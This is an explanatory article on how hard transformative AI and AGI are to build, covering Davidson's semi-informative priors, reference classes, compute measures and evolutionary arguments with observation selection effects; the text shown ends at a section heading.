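# How hard is it to build transformative AI? Base rates, computing power, algorithmic progress and arguments from complexity

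## What does it mean to ask how hard transformative AI is?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Governments, companies and private foundations want to know when it might arrive, and any forecast depends on a view of how hard it is to build. The only way to measure that difficulty directly would be to build such a system and record what it took, so forecasters rely on indirect evidence, such as how long other ambitious research programmes lasted, how evolution produced human intelligence, and how quickly computers and algorithms improve. They reach very different conclusions, partly because they use the same terms for different milestones.

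### Transformative AI and AGI

The definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it by its consequences and leaves open which human abilities it would have. A more detailed version of the definition gives three routes, any of which would probably be enough. AI systems might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transforms the world. They might do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly what human workers cost. Or an application of AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transformation.

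Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* because most people who came across the definition had pictured a smaller change than it requires, closer to the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than that of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition is still loose. As *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, Karnofsky's examples show which advances might qualify but leave unclear what it would mean for them to bring about change on that scale. Forecasters who need a date often substitute something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

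Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by capability. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's study for the same foundation, defines it as one or more computer programs that match any human at virtually every cognitive task and cost no more to run than the human would cost to employ. A collection of narrow programs working together would count. The cost condition is important, and several rival definitions lack it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists one that requires only the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult and another, from OpenAI's charter, that requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

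An AI system can be very capable and still have little impact. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do everything an engineer, a lawyer or a chemist does at a desk, but each hour of its work costs $5,000 in hardware and electricity. The system is AGI under a definition that ignores price but not under Davidson's, which includes one, and hardly any firm would buy its work. If the cost then fell to $50 an hour but regulators barred the laboratory from selling the service, the system would be AGI under both definitions, but it would not change the world outside the laboratory until somebody put it to use.

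Sarma and colleagues separate three stages for this reason: the capability exists, then organisations deploy it, then society changes measurably. The gaps can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. But Sarma and colleagues also note that software spreads almost at once, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that a capable enough system might help to deploy itself. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts people who tried a product, whereas the factory figure measures productivity.

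AI could also be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, while remaining worse than people at much else. Transformative AI could therefore be easier to achieve than AGI if a few abilities are enough, or harder if laws, firms and habits slow the adoption of cheap general software. Most technical arguments about difficulty are about AGI, so a reader who cares about impact has to adjust their difficulty estimates up or down.

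Neither term has a precise boundary. Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't name the step at which they entered it, though they can all agree later that they are above it. The essay places the world already in the cloud's thin outer edge, and mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that frontier systems should count as AGI now. Such vague terms are good enough for asking whether something is five or fifty years away, but not for settling whether it arrived last spring.

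### Difficulty as an amount

In the literature on AI forecasting, difficulty means the amount of some input that developers still need in order to succeed. Davidson uses three inputs: calendar years of effort, researcher-years (one person working for one year), and computation. People also call a task hard when it needs rare talent, when it is tedious, or when most who try it fail, but these senses don't help a forecaster much.

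How hard a problem is depends on whether we measure difficulty in researcher-years or calendar years. A problem that needs 100,000 researcher-years would take a field of 1,000 people a century and a field of 10,000 people a decade, so in calendar years it is ten times harder for the smaller field, even though both need the same number of researcher-years. This assumes that the ten-thousandth researcher contributes as much as the first, which is doubtful.

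Nobody knows the required amount, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible amounts. Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that, before looking at any details, one should be somewhat agnostic between an "easy" problem that takes a few decades and a "hard" one that takes thousands of years. The probabilities in such work are reasonable degrees of belief, not physical chances like the odds of a die.

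An estimate of the input still needed, unlike an estimate of the total since research began, requires a judgement about how far the field has come. Davidson deliberately avoids that judgement. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop from which historians usually date AI research. Each year since, this person has received one message giving the number of researchers, the computation they used, and the fact that AGI does not yet exist. The hermit knows nothing of chess programs or chatbots, and has to predict the years ahead from what other research efforts were like.

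### Starting from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of that kind of reasoning while working on a textbook. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recounts assembling a team in the 1970s to write a school course on judgement and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how much longer the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox's own guess had been as optimistic as the rest, but he recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished. The others, as far as he could remember, had taken between seven and ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

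The members had first taken what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named the inside view. They looked at their own plan, counted the chapters left and extrapolated from the chapters done. Fox's second answer was an outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases, here other teams writing a curriculum from scratch, are the reference class. The base rate is how often something happens within that class. Here, 60 percent of the teams finished.

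A base rate can supply a prior, the probability one gives to a claim before adjusting for a particular body of evidence. Fox also judged Kahneman's team to be slightly below average in skills and resources. Suppose such teams are 1.2 times as common among the failures as among the finishers. The prior odds of finishing were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by 1.2 gives odds of 1.25, so Fox's judgment lowers the probability of finishing from the base rate of 60 percent to about 56 percent.

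Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and Fox's memory of a few teams is weak evidence. Kahneman's argument for the outside view is more general. Each of the things that delayed the book (divorces, illnesses, trouble with bureaucracies) was too unlikely to appear in anyone's plan, but some trouble of this kind was very likely. The histories of other projects already include such trouble.

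For AGI, an inside view means asking how much computation training would take, which problems remain unsolved, or how far the best current systems fall short. These questions use the most relevant evidence, but a forecaster who misjudges which steps are necessary can get the answers badly wrong. In its summary of Davidson's work, Open Philanthropy treats the outside-view estimate as a starting point that this more detailed evidence can raise or lower.

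The weakness of an outside view is the choice of reference class. One could class AGI with the ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields are trying to build, and such fields often succeed within decades. One could also class it with the developments that transformed work and society, of which Davidson counts two good candidates in ten thousand years. AGI fits both descriptions, but the first makes it look more likely to arrive soon than the second does. Using no reference class can also lead to errors. Someone who knew only that a building had stood for a month might guess that it would stand for about another month, a mistake that anyone familiar with buildings would avoid. Fox had a closely matching class whose members' outcomes were already known. AGI has no such class, so an outside view of it gives looser guidance than the textbook story might suggest.

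### Counting computation

Computation is the input that forecasters can count most exactly. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed. The two are easy to confuse, and even Sarma and colleagues at one point describe training compute in operations per second, although it is a total.

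Training compute is all the FLOP that developers spend in training a model, that is, in adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Suppose they run 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

People usually describe figures this large in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A run on 100,000 such chips for the same time would be one order of magnitude larger, and a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. The unit is useful here because a forecaster may be unsure how much computing power transformative AI requires by a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude.

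A FLOP count doesn't measure how efficiently developers use the computation. If researchers find methods that reach the same performance with a quarter of the computation, a run of a given size can achieve what once took four times as much. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. With a fourfold gain, the run above has an effective compute of about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in base-year terms. In orders of magnitude, the two contributions add, so 25.9 from the hardware and 0.6 from the algorithms make 26.5. A requirement of, say, 10³⁰ FLOP is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which year's algorithms it assumes.

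Training is also only part of the cost. Developers train a model once, but every use of it takes more computation, and the cost of that computation largely determines whether the system meets the price clause in the definition of AGI.

### Impossible, out of reach, or slow

People who say AGI "can't be done" may mean that no amount of resources would ever produce it, that it needs far more resources than now exist, or only that it will take a long time.

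Sceptics often move from the second to the third as though one followed from the other, but the step depends on growth. Let R be the required input, S the present supply and *g* the factor by which supply multiplies each year. The wait in years is then

T = ln(R/S) / ln(*g*).

If the requirement is a thousand times the present supply, and supply quadruples every year, the wait is about five years. If supply grows 10 percent a year, the wait is about 73 years, and if it doesn't grow, it never meets the requirement. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that the wait can be short even when the shortfall is huge. If better algorithms lower R in the meantime, the wait is shorter still. A long wait can also occur without a shortage, as when Kahneman's team took eight years to finish its book despite having the people and money it needed.

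Impossibility is different from either, and Davidson treats it separately. His main models imply that AGI will arrive eventually if the inputs keep growing without limit, so he sets aside some probability for the hypothesis that it never will. He raises that probability to cover the chance that AGI is possible but needs so many independent achievements that a century of effort would make little progress. Combining the two hypotheses does not distort a forecast of the next few decades, because both imply no AGI in that period, but their implications differ over several centuries.

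Different evidence bears on each claim. Human brains are physical systems that perform every task in the definition of AGI, which is strong evidence that AGI is possible in principle, but does not show whether engineers can match them at a competitive price. Testing whether AGI is beyond present resources requires estimating the computation it needs, from the brain or from evolution, and comparing that with the supply of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. Estimating how long AGI will take requires growth rates, the base rates of comparable research programmes, and some idea of how many steps remain and whether they can be done in parallel. The failure to build AGI since 1956 is relevant to all three claims but does little to distinguish them, because decades without success would be expected if AGI were impossible, if it needed more resources than were available, or if it simply took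 a long time.

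## How often do ambitious research programmes succeed?

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, and it isn't obvious how much seventy years without success should lower a forecast. In 2021, Davidson combined the record of failure with base rates from other ambitious projects and estimated a chance of about 8 percent that someone builds AGI by the end of 2036. He calls this kind of estimate a semi-informative prior because it uses some information about similar projects but none about how AI systems work.

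### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson started from a puzzle posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past *k* days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100 percent, even after three days, which is too confident. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and began by giving equal weight to every value of that chance between 0 and 1. After *k* sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). We get the same answer if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and take the fraction of days with a sunrise.

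For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After *n* failures the rule gives the next year a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Davidson counted 64 failures up to 2020, which makes the chance for the following year 1/66. The chance that all sixteen years to the end of 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves 20 percent for AGI by 2036.

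Laplace's rule is far too optimistic when applied in 1956. With no failures on record, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds in its first year, and anyone at the Dartmouth workshop could have known that. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet, but a sensible person would have had doubts before anyone tried. Because the rule leaves out those initial doubts, its forecast is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

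The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 91 percent with one-year trials, 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials. Switching from years to months adds no information about AI, so it shouldn't change the forecast.

### Four inputs

Davidson kept the repeated trials but made four of Laplace's fixed choices adjustable:

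- the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds (1/2 for Laplace);
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast failures lower that chance;
- the start date, before which failures don't count;
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year or a given increase in computation.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as *v*. The forecaster then begins as though they had already seen *v* successes in *v*N trials. After *n* real failures the record holds *v* successes in *v*N + *n* trials, so the chance of success on the next trial is

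*v* / (*v*N + *n*) = 1 / (N + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, *v* = 1.

The number of virtual successes measures how firmly a forecaster holds the initial estimate. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50 percent chance of landing heads on the first toss, but ten tails in a row should change the estimate much more for the second coin. Suppose that the initial chance of AGI is 1/100 a year and a century of research then fails. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, which Davidson considers too small a change, since a century of failure had only a 37 percent chance if 1/100 was right. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/1100, which he considers far too large a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, connected this input to reference classes.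 A forecaster who has one closely matching class, whose members were all about equally hard, can be confident in the initial estimate and should use more virtual successes. AGI has no such class, which is a reason to use few.

With *v* = 1 the arithmetic becomes simple. The same cancellation as before gives the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials:

*m* / (N + *n* + *m* − 1).

If the first trial has a 1/N probability of success and no trials have failed yet, the chance of success within N − 1 trials is one half. With one trial per year, a first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years of research.

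Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability, with each calendar year as a trial, is 1/300. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next 16 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent. If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 such years, and the chance for the remaining ten will be 10/379, or 2.6 percent. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance falls from 8.9 percent to 5.6 percent, and with 1/1000 it falls from 1.5 percent to 0.9 percent. The figures for the end of 2026 are our calculations, not Davidson's.

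Nearly all of this decline comes from the shorter period rather than the extra failures. Someone who asks at the end of 2026 about the next sixteen years, through 2042, gets 16/385, which still rounds to 4.2 percent. Six more years without success barely change the estimate of someone who expected the work to take about three centuries.

Davidson concluded from the same algebra that failure so far is good evidence against people who were very optimistic in 1956 but gives little support to pessimism. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success within the next sixteen years falls from 94 percent at the start to 20 percent after 64 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, it falls only from 1.6 percent to 1.5 percent. Within this framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at around 1 percent is relying almost entirely on a belief that the task was extremely hard to begin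 with, rather than on the decades of failure.

The start date has only a modest effect on the estimate, as long as years with little technological progress count for less. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but also considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer about as powerful as his colleague's median estimate for the human brain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since the earliest societies. The chance then drops to 0.22 percent, because the calculation gives a Neolithic year the same weight as a modern one. When Davidson instead weights each year by an estimate of its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 trials, and the chance by 2036 is 3.1 percent.

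### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability affects the result most, and Davidson based it on four reference classes. For each class, the table gives the constraint he drew from it, the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from the formula above, and how informative he considered the class. The figures from the end of 2026 are again our arithmetic.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from end of 2026 | Davidson's view |
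|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000 | Above 0.5% | Above 0.3% | Most informative |
| Same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | |
| Same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9% or 4.2% | Below 5.6% or 2.6% | Weakly informative |
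| Development that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Below 4.8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% | Least informative |

Davidson listed eleven ambitious scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of success of 1/76. But the list includes only successes, so it can't show how often such efforts succeed. His conservative estimate of 1/300 is meant to correct for that selection, and it implies a median of 299 years, about four times as long.

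That correction to 1/300 implies that about 20 percent of programmes succeed within 75 years. About half of the eleven on the list, five or six, did so. For these to make up 20 percent, there would have to be about 27 comparable programmes in all, so besides the eleven achievements, about sixteen efforts would still have produced nothing after 75 years. That number may be right, but nobody has counted the failures. Davidson suggests two ways to collect better data. One is to list the central goals of many scientific fields and count how many were reached. The other is to take the technologies that people in, say, 1850 to 1920 predicted would be revolutionary and count how many exist. Either method would include the failures, as Seymour Fox's recollection of other curriculum teams did.

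One way to check the method is to apply it to other technologies that people are now trying to build. If AGI deserves a substantial chance because a scientific field is working on it, so do other ambitious technologies, and the chances might add up to an absurd number of revolutions per decade. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the work, similarly argued that the same prior should apply to treatments that extend life faster than people age, mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasting ten years ahead. If it does, and each of the four has been pursued without success for as long as AGI, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies about 0.2 expected successes among the five technologies between 2020 and 2036. That isn't absurd, but the sum grows with the length of the list. Davidson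 assumed ten such technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 successes among them in a decade, which gave him his upper limit of 1/100 for the first-trial probability. His figures are consistent if the ten fields have already been failing for about 90 years. If they had only just started, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would imply nearly one expected success in the decade. He has very little confidence in the exact limit.

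The argument from transformative developments starts from a common objection, that anything with as large an effect as AGI must be very unlikely. If such developments are rare, AGI must be rarer still, since it is only one of the things that could have that effect. Davidson puts the upper limit on its chance at 1/130 a year. Two cases in ten thousand years would give only 1/5000 if every year counted equally, but he assumes that the chance in a given year is proportional to the technological progress made in it, and modern years contain far more progress than ancient ones. The class can't support a precise figure, because it has only two cases and possibly neither matches AGI's impact.

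The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but their relevance to AGI is the least obvious. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated how long a set of notable conjectures, not selected for difficulty, had stayed open. It found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. At that rate, half of the open conjectures would be resolved within about 118 years. Unlike the list of eleven achievements, the data include conjectures that remain open, so they don't count only successes. But Davidson doubts that resolving a conjecture is like developing AGI. A proof is a single result that a few people can check, whereas AGI requires a system that works across many kinds of task at an acceptable price.

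He considers all four arguments fairly weak and didn't combine them with a formula. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### The reference-class problem

Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes. One is ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, cheap gold from lead and flight to the moon. Only the flight to the moon has succeeded, and it took thousands of years, so this class would suggest a very low chance per year. Another is the time from the first conception of a technology to its realisation. About a century passed between Babbage's designs and Turing's work on computers, which would suggest a chance near 1/100 per year, but more than two thousand years passed between the ancient Greeks'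 dreams of flight and the Wright brothers. Reviewers also proposed hard business problems, the gradual automation of jobs and the growth of the world economy, but Davidson isn't sure what numbers these would give.

This reference-class problem is large for AGI, because the base rates differ by a factor of ten or more. Davidson replies that one can still rank the classes by relevance. AGI differs from alchemy in that a large, well-funded scientific field has it as a central aim, most experts consider it possible in principle, and human beings already show that general intelligence can exist. These differences are a good reason to discount the ancient ambitions. They help less in choosing between 1/100 and 1/1000, and that choice alone changes the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 by a factor of six.

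Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, distinguished ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions clearly at the start, from papers that scatter key assumptions through the text. Davidson warns in his summary that the inputs are subjective, but a reader has to go well past the summary to learn how much depends on eleven successes and a judgement about how many failures to set against them.

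### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude unit, because research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. In one, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. In the other, it is a 1 percent increase in the training compute of the largest model.

He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If every additional researcher-year had the same chance of success, most of the probability of success in an exponentially growing field would fall within a period of about twenty years, and he thinks nobody should be that confident about the timing. Percentages also fit a common economic model of research, in which each 1 percent increase in cumulative effort raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage.

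To set the first-trial probability for researcher-years, Davidson asked how fast a typical field grows. Research effort in the United States grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014. He reasoned that if AI had grown at that rate, the forecast should match the one for calendar years. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year, so AI had gone through roughly two and a half times as many trials each year as a typical field. This raises the chance by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. Repeating the calculation from the end of 2026, with the same growth, gives about 5 percent.

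Computation needs a further assumption about how much it contributes compared with research. From gains in efficiency on an image-recognition test, Davidson estimated that one doubling of cumulative research is worth about five doublings of training compute. He averaged the results with others based on the computation in human brains and in evolution, and reached a central figure of 15 percent. His results for AGI by 2036, as of 2020, were:

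| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30 percent and put the other 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. To take a simpler case, suppose someone in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 years of failure is 61 percent under the first and 94 percent under the second, so after those failures the weights become 39 and 61 percent. This lowers the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.2 to 4.4 percent. Impossibility also gains weight, because it makes failure certain. With a first-trial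 probability of 1/300, an initial weight of 20 percent on impossibility grows only to 23 percent.

The outcome was 8 percent by 2036, with 1 percent and 18 percent as the results of deliberately cautious and deliberately aggressive inputs. By 2100 the central chance was only 20 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) read further dates from the same distribution and found about 11 percent before 2050 and a median beyond 2100. (Its summary also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent. That number is the chance by 2036 that follows from his actual figure of 1/300.)

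Measuring trials in compute implies an awkwardly large number of recent failures, because training runs have grown so quickly since 2020. Each 1 percent increase in compute counts as a trial, so a tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. If the largest run has grown a thousandfold since GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was the largest in Davidson's calculation, AI research has failed about 700 more compute trials, but only six more calendar-year trials.

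Another 700 failures lower the chance of AGI arriving soon only slightly, because Davidson's version had already counted some 4,000. It starts from the computing power a dollar could buy in 1956, and GPT-3 used nearly 18 orders of magnitude more. His published results for the version based on the exchange rate of five doublings imply a first-trial probability of about 1/6200. On that basis, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI falls from 2.2 percent just after GPT-3 to 2.1 percent after the additional 700 failures.

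The growth still to come makes a much larger difference. Davidson's central forecast was that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 20,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, and in this version growth on that scale gave a chance of about 9 percent. If a thousandfold increase has already happened and the 2036 forecast still holds, only a factor of about 20 remains, and the chance falls to 2.7 percent. If compute instead grows by another factor of a thousand by 2036, the chance is about 6 percent. We also calculated these figures ourselves, and the thousandfold increases are only for illustration. When an input grows fast, most of a forecast's probability can fall within the first few years, which leaves little for later years unless the growth continues for longer than the forecaster expected.

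### Does it make sense to speak of a first trial?

A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the prior "useless", objecting that AI research has no clear first trial and that, even if it did, one could infer nothing about later trials from the chance of success on the first.

Davidson's estimate doesn't depend on whether trials are counted in years or months, because he chooses the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25 percent chance of success within the first century, rather than by imagining what happened in 1956. Counting in months gives twelve times as many trials, each with about a twelfth of the chance. His estimate of the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.2 percent either way.

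The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is harder to defend. AGI was surely more likely to appear in 1970 than in 1957, when researchers had barely begun. Davidson examined a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the chance starts near zero and rises for some decades. Keeping the chance of success within the first century at 25 percent, he found that requiring two achievements instead of one raised the chance for 2020 to 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, because the model shifts probability from the early years to later ones. That result assumes we know nothing about how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that two remained, and applied Laplace's generous rule to each, the chance by 2036 would be 4 percent instead of 20.

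Davidson also points out that one can drop the trials and treat the framework as a curve showing how much effort AGI might take. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the curve gives a 25 percent chance that a century is enough, a 50 percent chance that three centuries are enough, and a 20 percent chance that AGI takes more than about 1,200 years. Someone who finds the idea of a first trial meaningless can still judge whether those figures look reasonable. He argues that other plausible curves, matched to the same beliefs about the first century, would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

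### The evidence it leaves out

The most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately kept all news of AI's abilities from his hermit. Given the same years, researchers and computation, the hermit would make the same forecast whether programs still couldn't recognise a handwritten digit or could already translate languages, write software and prove theorems. Almost anyone else would expect AGI sooner in the second case.

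In 2021, Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made his figures for the next few years too high, because the best systems were still far from human ability at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. As a simple correction, he suggested assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowered his overall estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. But surveys of experts gave higher chances for the coming decades than his prior did, and a colleague's estimate based on the computation needed for training gave slightly higher ones. If researchers and computation have grown as Davidson forecast, the hermit's estimate would now be close to 4.6 percent. A forecaster who has followed the field also has to judge how far AI systems have come since 2021.

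## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that intelligence is easy to produce?

None of Davidson's reference classes contains a case of somebody building a general intelligence, but evolution produced one without a designer or a plan. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that this should give engineers great confidence, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. His conclusion is stronger than the claim that AGI is possible in principle, because it is also about how soon engineers will succeed.

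Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two versions of the argument. Both rely on the premise, which Chalmers left unstated, that if evolution produced human intelligence on Earth, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolution. They call it non-hard if small, easily found improvements lead from the first nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence.

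The argument from problem difficulty has the further premise that if a problem isn't hard for evolution, it isn't extremely difficult for engineers, so they will probably solve it before long. The only further premise of the argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as took place in our evolutionary past. Engineers could then breed intelligent programs by copying candidates, varying them and keeping the best, so the argument doesn't depend on a general claim about their skill.

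The inference that engineers can build what evolution produced needs separate support. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence, because people can use theory and foresight while evolution depends on random mutation. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are relatively hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. However, evolution had far more time and much larger populations, and foresight may help more with some problems than with others. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that someone who was confident enough in engineers' ingenuity wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

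### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

The premise that intelligence isn't hard for evolution to produce is more doubtful than it looks. Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces a civilisation. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The effect doesn't apply to the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence is good evidence that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve.

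Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Imagine two possible worlds, each with a million planets that have life. In the easy world, one planet in ten produces a civilisation, which makes 100,000 civilisations. In the hard world, one planet in a million does, which makes only one. Suppose we start out thinking the two worlds equally likely, and then take into account that we exist.

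Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in a civilisation. All members of that group find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever world they are in. Our existence therefore doesn't favour either world, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, we also favour worlds in proportion to how many observers like us they contain. The easy world has 100,000 times as many civilisations, so if they are all about the same size and in situations like ours, the odds become 100,000 to 1 in its favour.

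The self-indication assumption supports the evolutionary argument so strongly that many people distrust it. Suppose all other evidence made a world where intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ a trillion trillion times as probable as a world where it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom reckon that someone who accepted the assumption should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. That person would also have to be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if they initially gave that idea any positive probability. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for the assumption and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

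The self-sampling assumption has its own difficulties, because the answer can change with the choice of group. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that life on Earth is no evidence that life starts easily, since we were bound to find it here either way. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) objects more generally that treating our existence as uninformative runs into the problem of old evidence. If we give every fact we already know a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, no known fact can support a theory, although scientists often use known facts to support theories.

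Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption can conclude, with little further argument, that evolving intelligence is not extraordinarily hard. Everyone else needs evidence that doesn't depend on our having evolved.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only one occurrence of each step necessary for human intelligence. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore informative even under the self-sampling assumption.

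The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses went on to develop large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors. Evolving this level of ability from a simple worm evidently doesn't take extraordinary luck, at least on a planet like ours.

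Luck could still have mattered before these animals evolved intelligence. They all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once, so the common design may have been an exceptionally lucky one. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages but always use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Luck could also have mattered in getting from intelligence like theirs to human intelligence. Crow intelligence may not scale up, just as a program that beats everyone at chess can't be extended into a general reasoner.

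No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this may not be evidence that the last stretch of evolution towards it is hard. Humans occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and drove many species to extinction, possibly including the Neanderthals. If the first species to reach that level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet, however easy the last stretch is.

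### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

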